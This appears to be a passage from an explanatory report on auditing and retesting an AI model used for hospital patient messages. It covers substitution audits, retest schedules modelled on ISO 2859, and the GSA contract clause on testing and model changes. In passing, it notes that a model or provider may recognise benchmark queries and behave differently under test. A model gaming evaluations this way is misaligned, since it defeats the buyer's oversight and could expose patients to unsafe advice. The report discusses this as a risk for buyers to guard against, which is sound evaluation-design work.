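The second row is a serious exception, because the test nearly always missed that substitute even at a rate of 25%, although it usually caught the same release from another provider. The researchers created the substitutions themselves by mixing answers from two models, so the results don't show how often real providers cheat. The 26 honest services exclude ten that compress the model heavily, add their own instructions or ignore the requested temperature.

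An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. But it requires the weights of the advertised model, which the hospital can't get if the model is closed. The hospital could instead collect ten answers to each of 100 realistic messages during the acceptance test, then repeat this every month and use D to compare the new answers with the original ones. This takes 1,000 queries a month and none of the nurses' time.

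Such a comparison can't detect a substitute model that was already in use during the acceptance test. It also can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one, such as a new style of greeting. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* warns that dishonest providers might detect benchmark queries and treat them differently, so a fixed set of messages becomes less reliable with use. An alarm should therefore prompt the nurses to judge more answers, but it isn't enough reason to reject the assistant.

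### When an acceptance should expire

The contract should state which changes to the model, or to the rest of the service around it, end the acceptance.

| Change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| New, retrained or compressed model | New acceptance test before the switch |
| New standing instructions, filters, temperature or routing | New acceptance test before the switch |
| Routine update to reference documents | Monthly sampling is enough |
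| New clinical guideline | Extra test on the messages it affects |
| New language or group of patients | No acceptance for those messages until the hospital has tested them |
| New AI judge | New calibration of the judge, but the acceptance stands |

The hospital will need 38.5 hours of a nurse's time to test each update, even one that makes no difference to patients. The seller also takes a small risk with every test. If it offers four updates a year, all at the acceptable failure rate, the chance that at least one fails its test is about 11%. A failed test does little harm if the hospital can keep using the old version in the meantime. The limits on resubmission apply if the seller tries again.

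While both versions are available, the hospital can also compare them on the same messages. Only messages that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help to decide which is better. Suppose there are ten such messages and the new version is wrong on nine of them. If the versions were equally good, the chance of a result at least this bad for the new one would be 11/1,024, or 1.1%. This comparison also needs fresh messages.

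### How industry tightens and relaxes inspection

The hospital had no series of lots at purchase, but once the assistant is in service, each month's answers can serve as a lot.

Under the 1999 edition of ISO 2859, a buyer begins with normal inspection. If two of five or fewer consecutive lots fail, the buyer switches to tightened inspection, which usually keeps the sample size but allows fewer defects. Five accepted lots in a row bring back normal inspection. If five lots fail during tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting lots until the supplier has improved its process. A supplier with a long good record and steady production can earn reduced inspection, which uses smaller samples, but loses it as soon as one lot fails.

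The hospital shouldn't copy these rules exactly, because they would react too slowly. Waiting for two failed lots would take at least two months, and the assistant answers about 83,000 messages a month. Unlike a factory's buyer, who can return a bad lot, the hospital can't recall advice that patients have already followed. It needs a rule that tightens inspection within the month.

### A retest schedule for the hospital

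The hospital could adopt this schedule:

- Each month, nurses judge 200 answers drawn at random from those sent to patients, at an even pace.
- If a fourth answer fails in any month, they immediately judge another 462 recent answers, also drawn at random.
- If more than five of those fail, the hospital suspends the assistant and nurses answer the messages.
- A confirmed critical failure, from any source, immediately stops the assistant from answering that kind of question.
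- After a year on the same version without a suspension, the monthly sample falls to 100, and the third failure triggers the extra test. A new version brings the sample back to 200.

The monthly sample takes a nurse about 17 hours. The binomial distribution gives the chance of an extra test, and the original plan's acceptance probability gives the chance that this test leads to suspension.

| True failure rate | Extra test in a given month | Suspension in a given month | Suspension within a year |
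|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.06% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 14% | 4.5% | 42% |
| 2% | 57% | 51% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 99% | 99% | almost 100% |

If an update pushes the failure rate to 2%, the hospital suspends the assistant after about two months on average. By then, patients have received roughly 3,300 bad answers, compared with about 800 at the acceptable rate. A larger increase shows up much sooner. If the rate jumped to 10% at the start of a month, the fourth failure would come after about six days, and a nurse would then need about five hours to find six more.

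Reducing the monthly sample to 100 would save about 100 hours a year, but the average delay at a 2% failure rate would rise from 2 to 3.4 months. The schedule also does not use evidence from earlier months. Three failures every month for half a year would never trigger an extra test, although 18 failures in 1,200 answers is a rate of 1.5%. An e-process could combine the results from all months without raising the risk of a false alarm.

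The hospital chooses which answers to check only after patients have received them, so the schedule measures the real failure rate even if the model recognized a test, the seller substituted another model or an update went wrong. But even a year's 2,400 answers are too few to find critical failures reliably, so for those the hospital has to rely on complaints, reports from pharmacists and the safeguards between the assistant and the patient.

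### The US government's contract clause

A buyer can follow such a schedule only if the contract gives it access and time. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, has written some of the necessary rights into a standard clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It is a class deviation, which means it applies until GSA withdraws or replaces it through formal rulemaking, as Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

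According to the law firm Wiley Rein, the clause applies when an agency buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model processes government data. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service (2026, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). Officials can also add contract changes of this kind to existing contracts, but GSA's rules require "appropriate consideration", according to a memo by GSA's senior procurement executive (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*).

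Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, sets out the provisions on testing and updates:

| Subject | What the clause provides | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The government can run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its users have it | The seller owes only "best efforts" to provide the tools and interfaces |
| Replacement models | Access to the new model alongside the old for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version | The seller owes only "reasonable efforts" |
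| Harmful changes | Notice of the change, its purpose, how the seller evaluated it and the harm found | The seller has seven days from when it identifies the change |
| Models from another company | Notice within five business days of that company's own notice | The seller owes only "best efforts" to give access to the replacement |

The right to test the deployed system matters most for detecting substitution, since a separate demonstration copy might run a different model. But the right covers automated assessments, so the results depend on the accuracy of an automated judge. A model may also recognize standard benchmarks. The government chooses what to assess, and an agency that wants to use the results to accept or reject a model still has to set its own failure rates, sample size and risks of error.

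Fifteen days would be enough for the hospital's test of 462 answers, which takes one nurse about a working week. A notice period is less useful if the buyer loses the tools it tests with. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told developers on September 30, 2026 that one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire 61 days later. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on the same day. A buyer that tested its models with that dashboard would have had to rebuild its tests before it could check a replacement.

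"Reasonable efforts" is a weak promise, and Zava doesn't read it as a guarantee of access. A seller that tried to provide the new model early but failed could argue that it had kept the contract. The notice of harmful changes also comes only after the change. If a seller takes a month to identify a harmful change and another week to report it, patients at a hospital with the same clause would by then have received about 100,000 answers from the changed model. The hospital should therefore ask for a firmer term that keeps the old version in service until the new one has passed.

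The government's strongest right is to suspend use of the model at any time. Will reports that the June draft allowed suspension only until the seller had dealt with the performance problem.

### What sellers objected to

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), objected that the June draft treated the contractor as the model's owner and operator, when most contractors only integrate or use it. The objection is fair because an integrator can't keep a model running after its developer retires it. The final clause partly addresses this by requiring less of the contractor when another company controls the retirement. But this leaves the buyer with little protection in those cases, so Zava suggests asking to see the developer's own notice.

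GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports concern that small firms would struggle to report every change because developers update their models so often. The Professional Services Council, a trade association, asked for a phased introduction and said that the June draft placed unworkable duties on developers of open-weight models (PSC, 2026). GSA has since limited the duties that contractors must pass on to subcontractors that handle government data. The final clause also requires notice only of material changes that make the model worse. This should mean fewer reports, but it lets the seller judge what counts as worse.

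The June draft would also have let the government test deployed models with undisclosed benchmarks, according to Alston Privacy. Secrecy stops a seller from tuning its model to the test, but it makes a bad result hard to dispute. A buyer can get most of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by publishing its rules for failure and keeping only the test messages secret, as the hospital does.

Some of the criticism continued after GSA published the final text. Palantir had asked for the whole rule to be withdrawn, and the Alliance for Digital Innovation said that parts of the final version could still keep technology companies out of the government market, as Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'*. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the government's right to assess models for "unsolicited ideological content" because she doesn't know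 exactly what that means. Without a clear meaning, such content is as hard to count as breaches of the hospital's first requirement, that the assistant must be safe.

US defense acquisition has stricter rules about when to test than GSA's clause, which gives agencies a right to test but doesn't require them to use it. By law, a major weapons program can't go beyond low-rate production until it has completed operational testing, in which typical military users try the system under realistic combat conditions. This rule suits equipment that stays much the same for years, but an AI model may change several times during one contract. The hospital could combine the two approaches by requiring a passed test before launch and before every later change of model.
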